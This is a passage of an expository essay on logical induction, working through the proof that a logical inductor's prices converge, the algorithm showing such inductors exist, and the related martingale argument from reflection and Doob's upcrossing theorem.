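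Suppose the price of φ has no limit. Then there are rational numbers p and ε > 0 such that the price falls below p − ε and rises above p + ε infinitely often. We need an efficiently computable trader that exploits such a market. The obvious candidate is the bookie who buys one share below p − ε and sells it back above p + ε. Garrabrant and colleagues use this bookie in a first sketch of the proof, where he makes 2ε on every swing "at no risk". The short version of their paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), contains only a sketch of this kind, with a warning that it leaves out crucial details.

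### Why the simple strategy needs repair

If p is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, the simple bookie buys below 30 cents and sells above 70 cents. His order jumps at both prices, which breaks the rule that strategies must be continuous.

The trader's order also jumps because it depends on what he bought earlier. Suppose the price is about 30 cents on Monday and 75 cents on Tuesday. He has a share to sell on Tuesday if Monday's price was 29.9 cents, but none if it was exactly 30. A trader's order must be continuous in all the prices so far, so he needs to be able to hold a fraction of a share.

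Garrabrant and colleagues consider continuity fairly easy to restore. They find the size of the trader's stake a subtler problem. Suppose he buys one share on every day that the price is low, and sells his whole stock when it is high. The number of shares he collects then depends on how long the price stays low. In their example, he buys 10 shares before his first sale, 100 before the next, then 1,000, and so on. If he always buys at 25 cents and sells at 75, his cash changes as follows:

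| Shares bought | Cash before the sale | Cash after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −$2.50 | $5 |
| 100 | −$20 | $55 |
| 1,000 | −$195 | $555 |
| 10,000 | −$1,945 | $5,555 |

He profits on every batch, but he doesn't exploit the market. If φ is false, his shares are worthless and he has only his cash, which falls to a new low before each sale. As long as nobody proves φ, it is false in some plausible world. His possible losses therefore have no limit, and a trader exploits a market only if his possible losses are limited.

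### The repaired trader

The trader in the full proof buys and sells gradually and never holds more than one share. How much he trades depends on two rates, which depend on the day's price x.

The buying rate b(x) is 0 as long as the price is at least p − ε/2. It rises steadily as the price falls from p − ε/2 to p − ε, and it is 1 at any lower price. The selling rate s(x) is its mirror image. It is 0 up to p + ε/2, rises steadily from there to p + ε, and is 1 at any higher price. With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the sloping parts are

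b(x) = 10 × (0.40 − x) for x from 0.30 to 0.40, and

s(x) = 10 × (x − 0.60) for x from 0.60 to 0.70.

If he has H shares at the start of the day, he buys (1 − H) × b(x) shares or sells H × s(x). He never does both, because a price can't be low and high at once. Write xₙ for the price on day n, Tₙ for the number of shares he buys that day (negative if he sells), and Hₙ for the number he has afterwards. His whole strategy is then

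Tₙ = (1 − Hₙ₋₁) × b(xₙ) − Hₙ₋₁ × s(xₙ)

Hₙ = Hₙ₋₁ + Tₙ.

He starts with no shares and doesn't trade on day 1.

The trader always holds between 0 and 1 shares. When he buys, he buys a fraction of what he would need to reach one share, and when he sells, he sells a fraction of what he holds. If the price stays at 25 cents for a thousand days, he buys enough on the first day to hold one share and buys nothing after that. If it stays at 35 cents, where the buying rate is 1/2, a trader who starts with no shares buys half a share, then a quarter, then an eighth, and never quite reaches one.

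The trader starts buying at p − ε/2 because the price is certain to fall further than that. If he started only at p − ε, he might hardly trade at all, because the price could dip below p − ε by smaller and smaller amounts, and his purchases would shrink with the dips. Starting at p − ε/2 means his buying rate reaches 1 every time the price falls below p − ε. His margin is smaller on some trades, though, since he may buy at a price only slightly more than ε/2 below p.

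### Four days of trading

Suppose the price is 0.35, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.75 on days 2 to 5.

| Day | Price | Rate | Trade | Shares held | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | b = 0.5 | buys 0.5 | 0.5 | −$0.175 |
| 3 | 0.25 | b = 1 | buys 0.5 | 1 | −$0.30 |
| 4 | 0.65 | s = 0.5 | sells 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.025 |
| 5 | 0.75 | s = 1 | sells 0.5 | 0 | $0.40 |

On day 3 the buying rate is 1, so he buys all of the half share he still needs to make up one share. Altogether he pays 30 cents for the share and receives 70 cents for it.

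The simple bookie would have bought at 25 cents and sold at 75, making 50 cents instead of 40. But the repaired trader can also profit from swings too narrow for the simple bookie. If the price alternated forever between 35 and 65 cents, the simple bookie would never trade, while the repaired trader would settle into buying and selling about a third of a share each cycle, earning about 10 cents each time.

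He would lose 30 cents if someone refuted φ after he bought on day 3, so the sketch's phrase "at no risk" is too strong. The full proof shows only that the risk is limited.

### The cash inequality

To show that the trader profits from every oscillating price, Garrabrant and colleagues compare each of his trades with an imaginary trade at the middle price p. When he buys Tᵢ shares at price xᵢ, his cash changes by −Tᵢxᵢ, which we can rewrite as

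−Tᵢxᵢ = Tᵢ(p − xᵢ) − pTᵢ.

The term −pTᵢ is the change in his cash if he had traded at p. The term Tᵢ(p − xᵢ) is what he gains by trading at xᵢ instead. Now add up all his trades through day n. Since his purchases minus his sales equal the shares he has left, the Tᵢ add up to Hₙ, and

cash = T₁(p − x₁) + … + Tₙ(p − xₙ) − pHₙ.

He buys only when the price is below p − ε/2. On those days Tᵢ is positive and p − xᵢ is more than ε/2. He sells only when the price is above p + ε/2, and then Tᵢ and p − xᵢ are both negative, so their product is positive again. Whether he buys or sells, he gains at least ε/2 for each share traded, compared with trading at p. Let Vₙ be the total number of shares he has traded by day n, counting purchases and sales alike. Then

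cash ≥ −pHₙ + (ε/2)Vₙ.

For the four days above, the inequality gives these minimum values:

| Day | Shares held (H) | Total traded (V) | Minimum cash | Actual cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −$0.20 | −$0.175 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −$0.40 | −$0.30 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −$0.10 | $0.025 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | $0.20 | $0.40 |

The inequality limits his losses because H is never more than 1 and V is never negative, so his cash can't fall below −p. His net worth can't either, since his shares are worth at least nothing in every world. (The true limit is slightly better. He must have traded at least as many shares as he has, so V is at least H, and his debt is at most p − ε/2, or 40 cents in the example.)

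It also shows that his profit is unlimited. Whenever the price is below p − ε, his buying rate is 1 and he ends the day with exactly one share, however much he had before. Whenever the price is above p + ε, his selling rate is 1 and he ends the day with none. We supposed that the price does both infinitely often, so his holding goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 infinitely many times. Each time, he buys at least one share in total and sells at least one. After m such cycles V is at least 2m, and since H is then 0,

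cash ≥ (ε/2) × 2m = mε.

In the example, he makes at least 20 cents per cycle, or $100 in 500 cycles. The price may also move back and forth between the two levels on its way up or down, but any extra trades this causes only add to V.

His cash therefore grows without bound, and his net worth is at least as large as his cash in every world. This is more than exploitation requires, because a trader's net worth needs to be unbounded only across the plausible worlds taken together, not in each of them. So he exploits the market. This contradicts the assumption that the market is a logical inductor, so the price of φ must have a limit.

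The inequality holds for any sequence of prices, even one that the agent chooses after reading the trader's program. So knowing exactly how the trader will respond to each price doesn't help her if she wants her prices to keep oscillating.

### Why the trader is fast enough

The logical induction criterion covers only traders who can write out their strategy for day n in polynomial time. This trader's order on day n depends on how many shares he has, which depends on every earlier price. If he wrote his holding as a single formula, it would grow too quickly to be written in polynomial time, because the formula for Hₙ contains Hₙ₋₁ three times, once on its own and twice inside Tₙ. His formula for day 20 would contain more than a billion copies of his holding on day 1.

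He avoids this by naming each intermediate result. The notation for trading strategies lets each line use the results of earlier lines, so he writes a line for his holding on day 2, uses its name in the lines for day 3, and so on. Garrabrant and colleagues count 3n + 2 lines for day n, which makes 302 lines on day 100 and 3,002 on day 1,000. Each day's lines differ from the previous day's only in their day numbers, so the time he needs grows roughly like n log n. He would still qualify under the stricter limit of n² steps that Garrabrant and colleagues mention as a possible alternative.

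The lines use only simple arithmetic. The buying rate in the example is 10 × (0.40 − x), replaced by 0 if it is negative and by 1 if it is more than 1. The notation can express this because it allows addition, multiplication and taking the larger of two numbers.

The program also contains the sentence φ and the rational numbers p and ε, which can be written exactly. All three are fixed, so they take the same amount of space every day. The trader doesn't have to calculate p and ε from market prices, because they are written into its program. The criterion forbids exploitation by any efficient program, including one that nobody would have known to choose. If the price oscillated between other levels, a program with different numbers would exploit the market, so the proof doesn't need a single trader that works for every pair of levels.

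### Why nobody has to prove or refute φ

Like the simple bookie, the trader earns money by reselling shares, so he never needs a proof or refutation of φ. The only fact the argument uses about a share's worth is that it can't be negative.

Garrabrant and colleagues need to assume more when a trader can't resell his shares at a profit. For example, they prove that if the digits of π are hard enough to predict, a logical inductor gives a probability of about 10%, for large n, to the claim that the nth digit is a 7. If the agent kept pricing such claims at 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying shares in one digit after another, since about one share in ten would eventually pay a dollar. He would also limit himself to one undecided share at a time. But he would have to keep checking which claims the deductive process had settled, and the theorem applies only to sentences that the axioms prove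 or refute. The trader who profits from oscillation can keep track of how much he has bought and sold without checking the deductive process at all.

The same reasoning applies after a sentence is proved. If the deductive process releases φ on day 50 but the price of φ keeps swinging between 0.25 and 0.75, the trader still exploits the market. A logical inductor's price therefore can't keep swinging after a proof either, and the theorem doesn't need a separate assumption that the agent accepts proofs.

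The proof requires the axioms to be consistent. If the deductive process released a contradiction, no world would be plausible from that day on, so there would be no further values of a trader's net worth to count. No trader could then exploit the market, however wildly its prices moved.

Garrabrant and colleagues give a second proof in appendix B.4, which derives convergence in a few lines from another theorem, preemptive learning. Applied to a single sentence φ, that theorem implies that the lower and upper limits of φ's price are equal, so the price converges. The proof is short only because most of the argument is in the proof of preemptive learning. That proof uses a trader that copies many other traders and must check when each has secured a profit. As *e roi lemma* explains, the trader checks by simulating the whole market from scratch, so it may not detect a profit secured on day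 1,000 until an immensely long time later.

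## Can any reasoner meet the requirement, and when does it settle?

An agent who does no reasoning and prices every sentence at 50 cents forever has credences that converge, but traders can easily exploit her. The convergence theorem is about agents who resist every efficient trader, and it would have little force if no such agent could exist. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an agent can exist, whatever the deductive process, by describing a program that computes her prices.

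The algorithm has three parts. TradingFirm merges all the efficient traders into one and uses Budgeter to cap what each can lose. MarketMaker then sets the day's prices so that the merged trader gains almost nothing.

### Prices that leave a trader almost nothing to gain

MarketMaker has the trader's strategy before it sets the day's prices, so it can search for prices at which his orders do no harm.

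For a single sentence φ, a rule adjusts any price x by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at that price. If the result is above 1, the rule replaces it with 1, and if it is below 0, with 0. As Fletcher explains in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (2017), this rule pushes the price up when the trader would buy and down when he would sell. A price that the rule leaves unchanged is a fixed point.

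The trader can't profit at a fixed point. If he buys, the rule pushes the price up, so the price can stay the same only if it is already $1, and a share bought for $1 can't make a profit. If he sells, the price must already be $0, so he receives nothing for a share that may cost him $1.

A fixed point always exists because the trader's order is a continuous function of the price. For one sentence, the graph of the new price against the old one crosses a square from its left edge to its right edge without a jump, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two prices are equal. For many sentences at once, Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this fact to cubes with any finite number of dimensions.

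Suppose one trader buys 0.8 − x shares at a price of x dollars, and another buys 3 × (0.4 − x), where a negative number means a sale. Together they order 2 − 4x shares, so the fixed point is 50 cents. At that price, the first trader buys 0.3 of a share and the second sells 0.3. The price is an average of their opinions, 0.8 and 0.4, weighted by how much each trader's order changes with the price.

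An exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, but the agent's prices must be fractions. MarketMaker therefore accepts any prices at which the trades on day n gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. It tries finite lists of fractions one after another until one passes. Some list must pass, because prices close enough to the fixed point barely change the trader's gain. The permitted gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a dollar and so on, so the trader's total gain always stays below a dollar.

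### A market with one sentence and one trader

Suppose φ is the only sentence and the trader from the convergence proof is the only trader. As before, p = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, so he buys only below 40 cents and sells only above 60.

If he has no shares and MarketMaker uses exact fixed points, the price can't fall below p − ε/2, which is 40 cents. At any lower price he would buy, and a price at which he buys is a fixed point only if it is $1. At 35 cents, for example, he would order half a share, and the rule would raise the price to 85 cents. So he never buys anything, and the price never falls far enough to begin a swing.

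The permitted error lets the price fall slightly further. If he buys T shares on day n at a price below p − ε/2, he gains at least T × (1 − p + ε/2) in the world where φ is true. MarketMaker allows him at most 2⁻ⁿ, so

T ≤ 2⁻ⁿ / (1 − p + ε/2).

If he starts the day with no shares, the lowest possible prices are as follows:

| Day | Permitted gain | Lowest price | Shares he buys at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
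| 2 | 25¢ | 36.1¢ | 0.39 |
| 5 | 3.1¢ | 39.5¢ | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.1¢ | 39.98¢ | 0.002 |

The condition limits the trader's gain, not the price, so he can buy a small amount quite cheaply. Fletcher describes the permitted error differently, saying that the trader can buy only at prices above 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

The limits for all the days add up to 1/(1 − p + ε/2) shares, so he can never buy more than that in total. Every full swing of the price, from above p + ε to below p − ε and back, makes him buy a whole share and sell it again, so the number of full swings is finite. In the example the total limit is 1.67 shares, so there can be at most one full swing. (In fact there can't be even one, because half of that total is the limit for day 1, when he doesn't trade.) The total limit is higher when p is close to 1, because each share can gain only a little. With p = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, a share that costs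 94 cents can gain only 6, and the limit allows up to 16 swings.

The price in this small market can still oscillate between other levels. It could alternate forever between 45 and 95 cents, since a trader with no shares does nothing at either price. To rule out every oscillation, the market needs a trader for every pair of levels.

### Merging all the efficient traders

No program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial f instead of trying to pick out the efficient traders. On day n, it runs the program for f(n) steps, and if the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, it places no orders for that trader. The traders on this list are exactly the efficient ones.

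Adding up all the traders' orders wouldn't be enough, because one trader's losses could cancel another's profits. If one trader makes a dollar a day and another loses a dollar a day, their combined orders break even. That total wouldn't cause MarketMaker to change the prices, so the successful trader would go on exploiting the market.

Budgeter prevents this by giving each trader a budget of b dollars. If his orders have already lost b dollars in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all his later orders. Otherwise, it scales down today's order if necessary so that he can't lose more than he has left. Suppose his budget is $1 and he is 60 cents down in some plausible world. If today's order would lose another 80 cents there, Budgeter halves the order. A trader who never comes close to his limit trades exactly as before.

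Proofs influence the prices only through these budgets, since MarketMaker never uses the deductive process. Once the process releases φ, a trader that keeps selling shares in φ for less than a dollar loses money in every plausible world until its budget is gone. A trader that buys those shares can't lose money on them, so the buyers remain and push the price up.

Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a trader will need, so TradingFirm runs a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget from $1 up. The copy of the kth trader with budget b starts on day k and places 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ times the trader's normal order. With these weights, the copies can lose at most $2 in total.

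Suppose that the kth trader exploits the market. His losses stay within some budget b, even if he misses the first k − 1 days, so the copy with that budget makes a fixed fraction of his unlimited profit. Since the other copies lose at most $2 in total, TradingFirm also makes an unlimited profit. But MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's profit below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

The agent who runs this algorithm resists the traders by computing for far longer than they do. Each day she runs the programs of more traders, then searches for prices that defeat all of them together. The construction therefore doesn't show that an agent with only as much computing time as the traders could resist them.

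### What the credences settle on

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limits of a logical inductor's prices form a coherent probability distribution over all the worlds that are consistent with the axioms. By a theorem that Haim Gaifman published in 1964, they need to check only three things:

- If the axioms prove φ, its limit is 1.
- If the axioms refute φ, its limit is 0.
- If the axioms rule out φ and ψ being true together, the limit for "φ or ψ" is the sum of the limits for φ and ψ.

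If any of these failed, some trader could exploit the market. Suppose φ and ψ can't both be true and their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents, but the price of "φ or ψ" settles at 60 cents. A trader waits until the process has released enough sentences to rule out φ and ψ both being true, and until all three prices are close to their limits. From then on, he sells one share in φ and one in ψ every day and buys one in "φ or ψ", which earns him about 10 cents a day. The payouts on his shares cancel out in every plausible world, because if one of the two sentences is true, he is owed a dollar and owes a dollar. The starting day can be a fixed number in his program, so he doesn't have to work it out.

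This proof uses the convergence theorem. If the prices kept moving, "φ or ψ" might be too cheap on some days and too expensive on others, and a trader who always bet in the same direction could lose as much as he made.

The limit for an undecidable sentence is strictly between 0 and 1, a property that Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism. Suppose the axioms don't refute φ, but its price falls towards 0. A trader buys one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. He spends no more than a dollar in total, but his number of shares grows without limit. Because φ is never refuted, it is always true in some plausible world, and his net worth in those worlds has no upper bound. If the price of an unprovable sentence rose towards 1, a trader could sell shares in the same way. A logical inductor that learns from Peano arithmetic therefore never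 becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because the axioms neither prove nor refute it.

The case against dogmatism is weaker than the case against oscillation. The trader who bets on oscillation gets richer in every plausible world, whereas the trader who bets against dogmatism gets richer only if φ is true. If φ is false, he loses up to a dollar, and if it is undecidable, his shares never pay anything. Someone who thinks a bettor should count only if he profits in every plausible world could accept the argument for convergence and reject the argument against dogmatism.

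An agent can also have coherent limits and still lose without end. If we average the prices of two logical inductors, the averages converge to coherent limits. But *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, a post on a research forum, constructs two logical inductors for which a weighted average is not a logical inductor, so some efficient trader can exploit the averaged prices.

The theorems don't single out one correct set of limits either. Another post, *universal inductors*, describes a variant whose prices form a probability distribution every day, not only in the limit. It leaves open whether the limits of two such inductors can differ by more than a constant factor.

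### No general way to tell when

Garrabrant and colleagues prove in Proposition 5.5.1 that if a logical inductor's axioms can represent computable functions, then no computable function gives a day by which its price for each theorem will have settled. Such a function f would take any provable sentence φ and any margin ε, and the price of φ would be above 1 − ε on every day after day f(φ, ε).

If f existed, we could use it to decide whether any given sentence φ is provable. We would run two searches side by side:

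1. Look through all possible proofs for a proof of φ.
2. Look through all days n and whole numbers b for a case where n is later than f(φ, 1/b) but the price of φ on day n is 1 − 1/b or less.

If φ is provable, we eventually find a proof, and the search through prices finds nothing because f rules out any such case. If φ isn't provable, we never find a proof, but the limit of its price is below 1 by non-dogmatism. For a large enough b, the price therefore eventually stays below 1 − 1/b, and the search through prices succeeds. One of the two searches always ends, and we can tell from which one it is whether φ is provable. But no program can decide this for every sentence of such a theory, so f can't be computable.

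Each theorem still has a day after which its price stays above 99 cents, and a program could print the number of that day, but there is no general procedure for finding it. If the price of φ is 97 cents on day one million, φ may be a theorem whose price will approach $1, an undecidable sentence whose price will stay near 97 cents, or a false sentence that nobody has refuted yet.

For any sentence and any pair of levels, we can calculate a limit on how many times the price swings, but not when the last swing will happen, because any length of time can pass between swings. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, TradingFirm as a whole gains less than $1, and the other copies lose at most $2. So the copy of the kth trader with budget b gains less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars before TradingFirm scales it down. The trader from the convergence proof needs a budget of only $1 and gains at least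 ε from each full swing. If he is kth on the list, the price can make fewer than 7 × 2ᵏ/ε full swings around his levels after day k. Even if he were only 100th on the list and ε were 0.2, this would allow about 4 × 10³¹ swings.

This limit applies to their algorithm, not to logical inductors in general. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. We could set every price to 0 on day 23, or make the price of φ swing a trillion times before it settles, and still have a logical inductor. So the criterion alone doesn't limit the number of swings.

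### Known rates and cheaper algorithms

Solomonoff induction, an older theory of prediction, also limits total error without giving a time by which the predictions settle. Its predictor forecasts a sequence of bits by weighing every program that might produce them. Its error on each bit is 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct value. If the shortest program for the sequence is k bits long, these errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, or about 693 plus the constant for a program of 1,000 bits. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) proves bounds for sequences in which only some of the bits follow a pattern, such as those where every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. An earlier result had shown that the predictor learns such bits, but not how quickly. These bounds don't carry over to logical inductors, and Solomonoff's predictor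 isn't computable. *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes* (2024) also studies rates, and extracts explicit bounds from convergence theorems about random processes.

Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor's prices to settle in fewer days if it spends longer computing each day's prices, but they don't measure this tradeoff. They also don't give a definite running time for their algorithm, because the running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. The algorithm is certainly slow. If the merged order mentions 30 sentences, MarketMaker may have to check more than a billion combinations of truth values for each list of prices it tries. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, still presents the 2016 criterion as one answer to the question of how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

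The choice of polynomial time matters less than it might seem. According to *Logical Inductors Contain Logical Inductors over Other Complexity Classes*, an ordinary logical inductor's prices also resist exponential-time traders if we sample the prices only on certain days, spaced further and further apart. An agent who can resist polynomial-time traders can therefore resist these slower, cleverer ones too, provided that she has many more days to think between trades.

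To reduce the computation the algorithm needs, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest choosing a narrow subject, admitting only traders who run in constant or linear time, and finding approximate prices by standard numerical methods. They regard it as an open empirical question whether this would work well. Restricting the traders might also remove the agent's guarantee of convergence. The trader in the convergence proof needs slightly more than linear time to write out his strategy, so a linear-time limit would exclude him unless someone found a shorter way to write it.

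## What does planning coherently for one's future beliefs already guarantee?

The bookie who buys low and sells high may be left with a worthless share, so his strategy fails the classical requirement that a bookie be certain to profit while knowing only the agent's present credences. Anyone who accepts that requirement needs a different argument for convergence.

Philosophers had such an argument well before logical induction. It concerns an agent's current expectations about her future credences. If no bookie who follows the classical rule can exploit those expectations, and one further assumption about probability holds, then she must be certain that her credence in φ will settle.

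### Changing one's mind without certainty

The argument grew out of Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism. Conditionalization applies only when an agent becomes certain of some evidence, but Skyrms quotes Jeffrey's 1968 remark that an observation rarely or never directly raises someone's credence in a proposition to 1. For Jeffrey, it can be "probabilities all the way down, to the roots", a line that opens a 2017 book chapter titled *Radical Probabilism*.

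Suppose a doctor looks at a blurred X-ray, and her credence that a bone is broken rises from 0.3 to 0.8. She may be unable to name any proposition that she has become certain of. Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. Say she thinks the patient has a 0.5 chance of needing surgery if the bone is broken and no chance otherwise. If the X-ray doesn't change these conditional credences, then under his rule her credence that the patient needs surgery should rise from 0.15 to 0.40.

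Jeffrey's rule covers how a change in one credence should spread to others, but not how much the X-ray should have changed the doctor's credence. In *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, Skyrms (2006) shows that a radical probabilist's credences are still constrained, without assuming any model of how beliefs change. He applies the ban on Dutch books over time to an agent's credences about her own later credences. He treats coherence over time as the basic requirement, and needs extra assumptions to recover the familiar rules for credences held at a single moment.

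### A Dutch book against inconsistent plans

The constraint is condition M, which Michael Goldstein proposed in 1983 and Bas van Fraassen in 1984, under the name "reflection". Write P₀ for the agent's credences today and P₁ for her credences tomorrow. Condition M requires that

P₀(φ, given that P₁(φ) = a) = a.

If she supposes that her credence in φ will be 0.7 tomorrow, then on that supposition her credence in φ today should also be 0.7.

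Let φ be the claim that the bone is broken, and suppose the doctor is waiting for a second X-ray. She thinks there is a 0.5 chance that tomorrow her credence in φ will be 0.7. But on the supposition that it will be, her credence in φ today is only 0.6. A bookie can then make the same three trades as in Talbott's example, with her own later credence in place of T:

1. He sells her, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if her credence tomorrow is 0.7.
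2. He buys a share in φ from her for 60 cents, on the understanding that the trade lapses and he gets his money back if her credence tomorrow isn't 0.7.
3. If her credence tomorrow is 0.7, he sells the share back to her for 70 cents.

If her credence turns out to be something else, she loses the 5 cents she paid for the ticket. If it is 0.7, she makes 5 cents on the ticket and loses 10 on the share, so she again loses 5 cents. The bookie's sure profit is always the gap between the two credences (here 0.1) times the chance she gives the supposition (here 0.5). If her conditional credence were too high instead of too low, he would sell her the share first and buy it back the next day.

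This bookie follows the classical rule, since he knows only the prices the doctor quotes today. He doesn't need to know whether her credence tomorrow will be 0.7, because the share changes hands only if her credence is 0.7.

As in a Dutch book at a single moment, the fault he exploits is that she puts two prices on the same thing. Today she charges 60 cents for a share in φ, sold on condition that her credence will be 0.7 tomorrow. If her credence is 0.7 tomorrow, she will charge 70 cents for a share that pays the same.

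If her credence tomorrow could be any number, she may give each exact value a probability of 0, which would make a bet on an exact value pointless. The bookie can use a narrow range instead. If her credence in φ is 0.60 on the supposition that tomorrow's credence will be between 0.69 and 0.71, he still makes at least 9 cents on the share whenever it changes hands.

Condition M suits an agent who regards her future changes of mind as the result of learning, and the rest of this argument applies only to such an agent. The condition is not reasonable for every change of mind. For example, someone who knows she will be drunk tonight may expect to be 95% confident by midnight that she can drive home safely. That gives her no reason to be 95% confident now, although a bookie could profit from the difference.

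### Today's credence as an average

Condition M makes today's credence an average of the credences the agent may have tomorrow. Suppose she gives a 0.25 chance to tomorrow's credence being 0.7 and a 0.75 chance to its being 0.3. On the first supposition she must have credence 0.7 in φ, and on the second 0.3, so her credence in φ today must be

0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4.

The bookie can make his bets depend on the whole course of her credences so far as well as on the latest one. Write xₙ for her credence in φ on day n. The same Dutch book then shows that, on the supposition that her credences up to day n will be x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, her credence in φ today should be xₙ. The same averaging, done from day n instead of from today, gives

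E[xₙ₊₁, given x₁, …, xₙ] = xₙ,

where E stands for her expectation, the average of the possible values weighted by her probabilities. Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

An agent whose credence is a martingale may expect it to move a lot, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average. If she were certain that it would be 0.7 tomorrow, it would have to be 0.7 already. If it is 0.4 today, she can't be sure that it will pass 0.6 next week.

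### How buying low and selling high proves convergence

Joseph Doob proved that a martingale which stays between two fixed bounds has a limit with probability 1. Credences stay between 0 and 1, so an agent who satisfies condition M must give probability 1 to her credence having a limit. Skyrms drew this conclusion in his 1994 paper on convergence and again in *The structure of radical probabilism* (1997), which derives long-run convergence and the value of knowledge from coherence over time.

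Doob's proof uses the same trade as the argument from oscillation, here with the levels 0.40 and 0.60. The bettor stops on day n, and we value any share he still holds at that day's price.

By the agent's own lights, he should expect to gain nothing. He decides when to hold a share by looking only at prices so far, and she expects the next change in price to be zero whatever the prices have been. Yet he makes at least 20 cents on every upcrossing. The only way for his average gain to be zero is for him to lose as much, on average, on a share he hasn't sold by day n. He paid at most 40 cents for that share, so he can't lose more than that on it. If U is the number of upcrossings by day n, then

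0 ≥ 0.20 × E[U] − 0.40, and so E[U] ≤ 2.

For any two levels a < b, the same reasoning gives E[U] ≤ a/(b − a). Leike and Hutter (2018) point out in *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales* that this inequality has several versions, which differ because their proofs estimate the gain or loss on the unfinished trade in different ways.

The expected number of upcrossings by day n is at most 2, however large n is. Suppose the agent gave even a 1% chance to infinitely many upcrossings. Then for some large enough n, she would give a chance of nearly 1% to at least 1,000 upcrossings by day n, which would make the expected number at least almost 10. The same argument rules out any other positive chance, so the probability of endless swings between 0.40 and 0.60 must be 0. This holds for every other pair of rational numbers too. Since all these pairs can be put in a single list, the probability that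 her credence swings forever between at least one pair is also 0. A credence that never converged would have to swing this way, so she must give probability 1 to her credence converging.

In Doob's proof, a coherent agent can't expect her credences to swing many times, because she regards the bettor's strategy as a fair gamble. In logical induction, by contrast, unlimited profit for the bettor means the agent is flawed.

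### Where countable additivity comes in

The further assumption is countable additivity, the rule that if no two events in an infinite list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Doob's proof uses it to extend a result about what happens by day n to what ever happens, and again to extend the result from each pair of levels to all pairs at once.

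De Finetti, whose betting definition of credence this subject uses, rejected countable additivity as a requirement of coherence. He wanted to allow cases such as picking a whole number when every number is equally likely. Each number must then have probability 0, since any larger probability, added up over enough numbers, would exceed 1. Countable additivity would then give a total probability of 0, although it is certain that some number is picked.

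An agent with probabilities like these can satisfy condition M and still be certain that she will oscillate. Suppose she is certain that her credence will stay at 0.5 until some day and then swing between 0.3 and 0.7 forever. She thinks the swings are equally likely to begin on any day, so she gives each day probability 0. She is therefore certain, for any given day, that the swings won't have begun by then and that her credence will still be 0.5. So condition M holds for every course of credences to which she gives positive probability, and a bookie can't exploit her with bets on what her credence will be up to any fixed date.

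The agent would lose less if she gave up countable additivity only when combining the pairs of levels. Finitely many pairs cover every swing wider than 0.01, so she would still be certain that her credence doesn't swing forever by more than 0.01, or any other margin chosen in advance. But she couldn't conclude that it has an exact limit.

Sandy Zabell took up this problem for Skyrms's argument in *It All Adds Up* (2002), using a theory of finitely additive probability to which Roger Purves, William Sudderth and David Lane contributed. In part of that theory, an agent builds her probabilities for an infinite future out of conditional probabilities, one day at a time. The agent in the example can't have built hers this way. If she had, giving no chance each day to the swings beginning the next day would have led her to give no chance to their ever beginning.

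Shafer and colleagues face a similar choice in their game between a bettor and the world. They call their counterpart of countable additivity their most controversial axiom, assume it at first to simplify their proofs, and then show that their main results don't need it. The infinite team of bookies who cover every pair of levels shows why. All of them trade the same share at the same price, and their fractions of a share add up to at most one. The whole team therefore makes a single finite trade on any day, so the argument needs no assumption about infinite sums of different gambles.

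### The bettor who reinvests

The bettor in Doob's proof never holds more than one share, so he makes the same 20 cents on every swing however rich he becomes. Shafer and colleagues use this version in one proof, but in their proof of the zero-one law, the bettor stakes all his money each time.

Suppose he starts with $1. When the credence is 0.40, he spends the dollar on 2.5 shares, and when it reaches 0.60, he sells them for $1.50. At the next low he can afford 3.75 shares, which he sells for $2.25, and after the third rise he has about $3.38. In general, each upcrossing multiplies his money by at least b/a, so after k upcrossings he has at least

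(b/a)ᵏ

dollars. After ten rises from 0.40 to 0.60 that is $57.67, while the bettor with one share has made $2.

Reinvesting makes the bettor's winnings grow faster, and he can't lose more than his original dollar because he spends only money he already has. But if someone refutes φ while he is holding shares, he loses everything, including his winnings from earlier swings. The bettor with one share would lose at most 40 cents and keep the rest.

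Any argument of this kind needs a limit on debt. With unlimited credit, a gambler could bet $1 on a fair coin, double his stake after every loss, and stop at the first win. He would finish $1 ahead with probability 1, and he could repeat this to win as much as he liked. Since he could do so even though every bet was fair, his profit would not be evidence about the coin.

Miyabe and Takemura (2011), in *Convergence of random series and the rate of convergence*, consider any betting strategy whose stakes stay bounded, which excludes doubling. They prove that a prudent bettor, one who can never lose more than his starting capital, can become rich without limit unless the winnings from the bounded strategy either converge or swing without limit both up and down. Like Shafer and colleagues, they assume no probabilities for what will happen.

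If a bettor buys one share in φ and keeps it forever, their winnings rise and fall with the agent's credence, so they stay within a dollar of zero. Because these winnings are bounded, Miyabe and Takemura's result implies that some prudent bettor grows rich without limit unless the credence converges.

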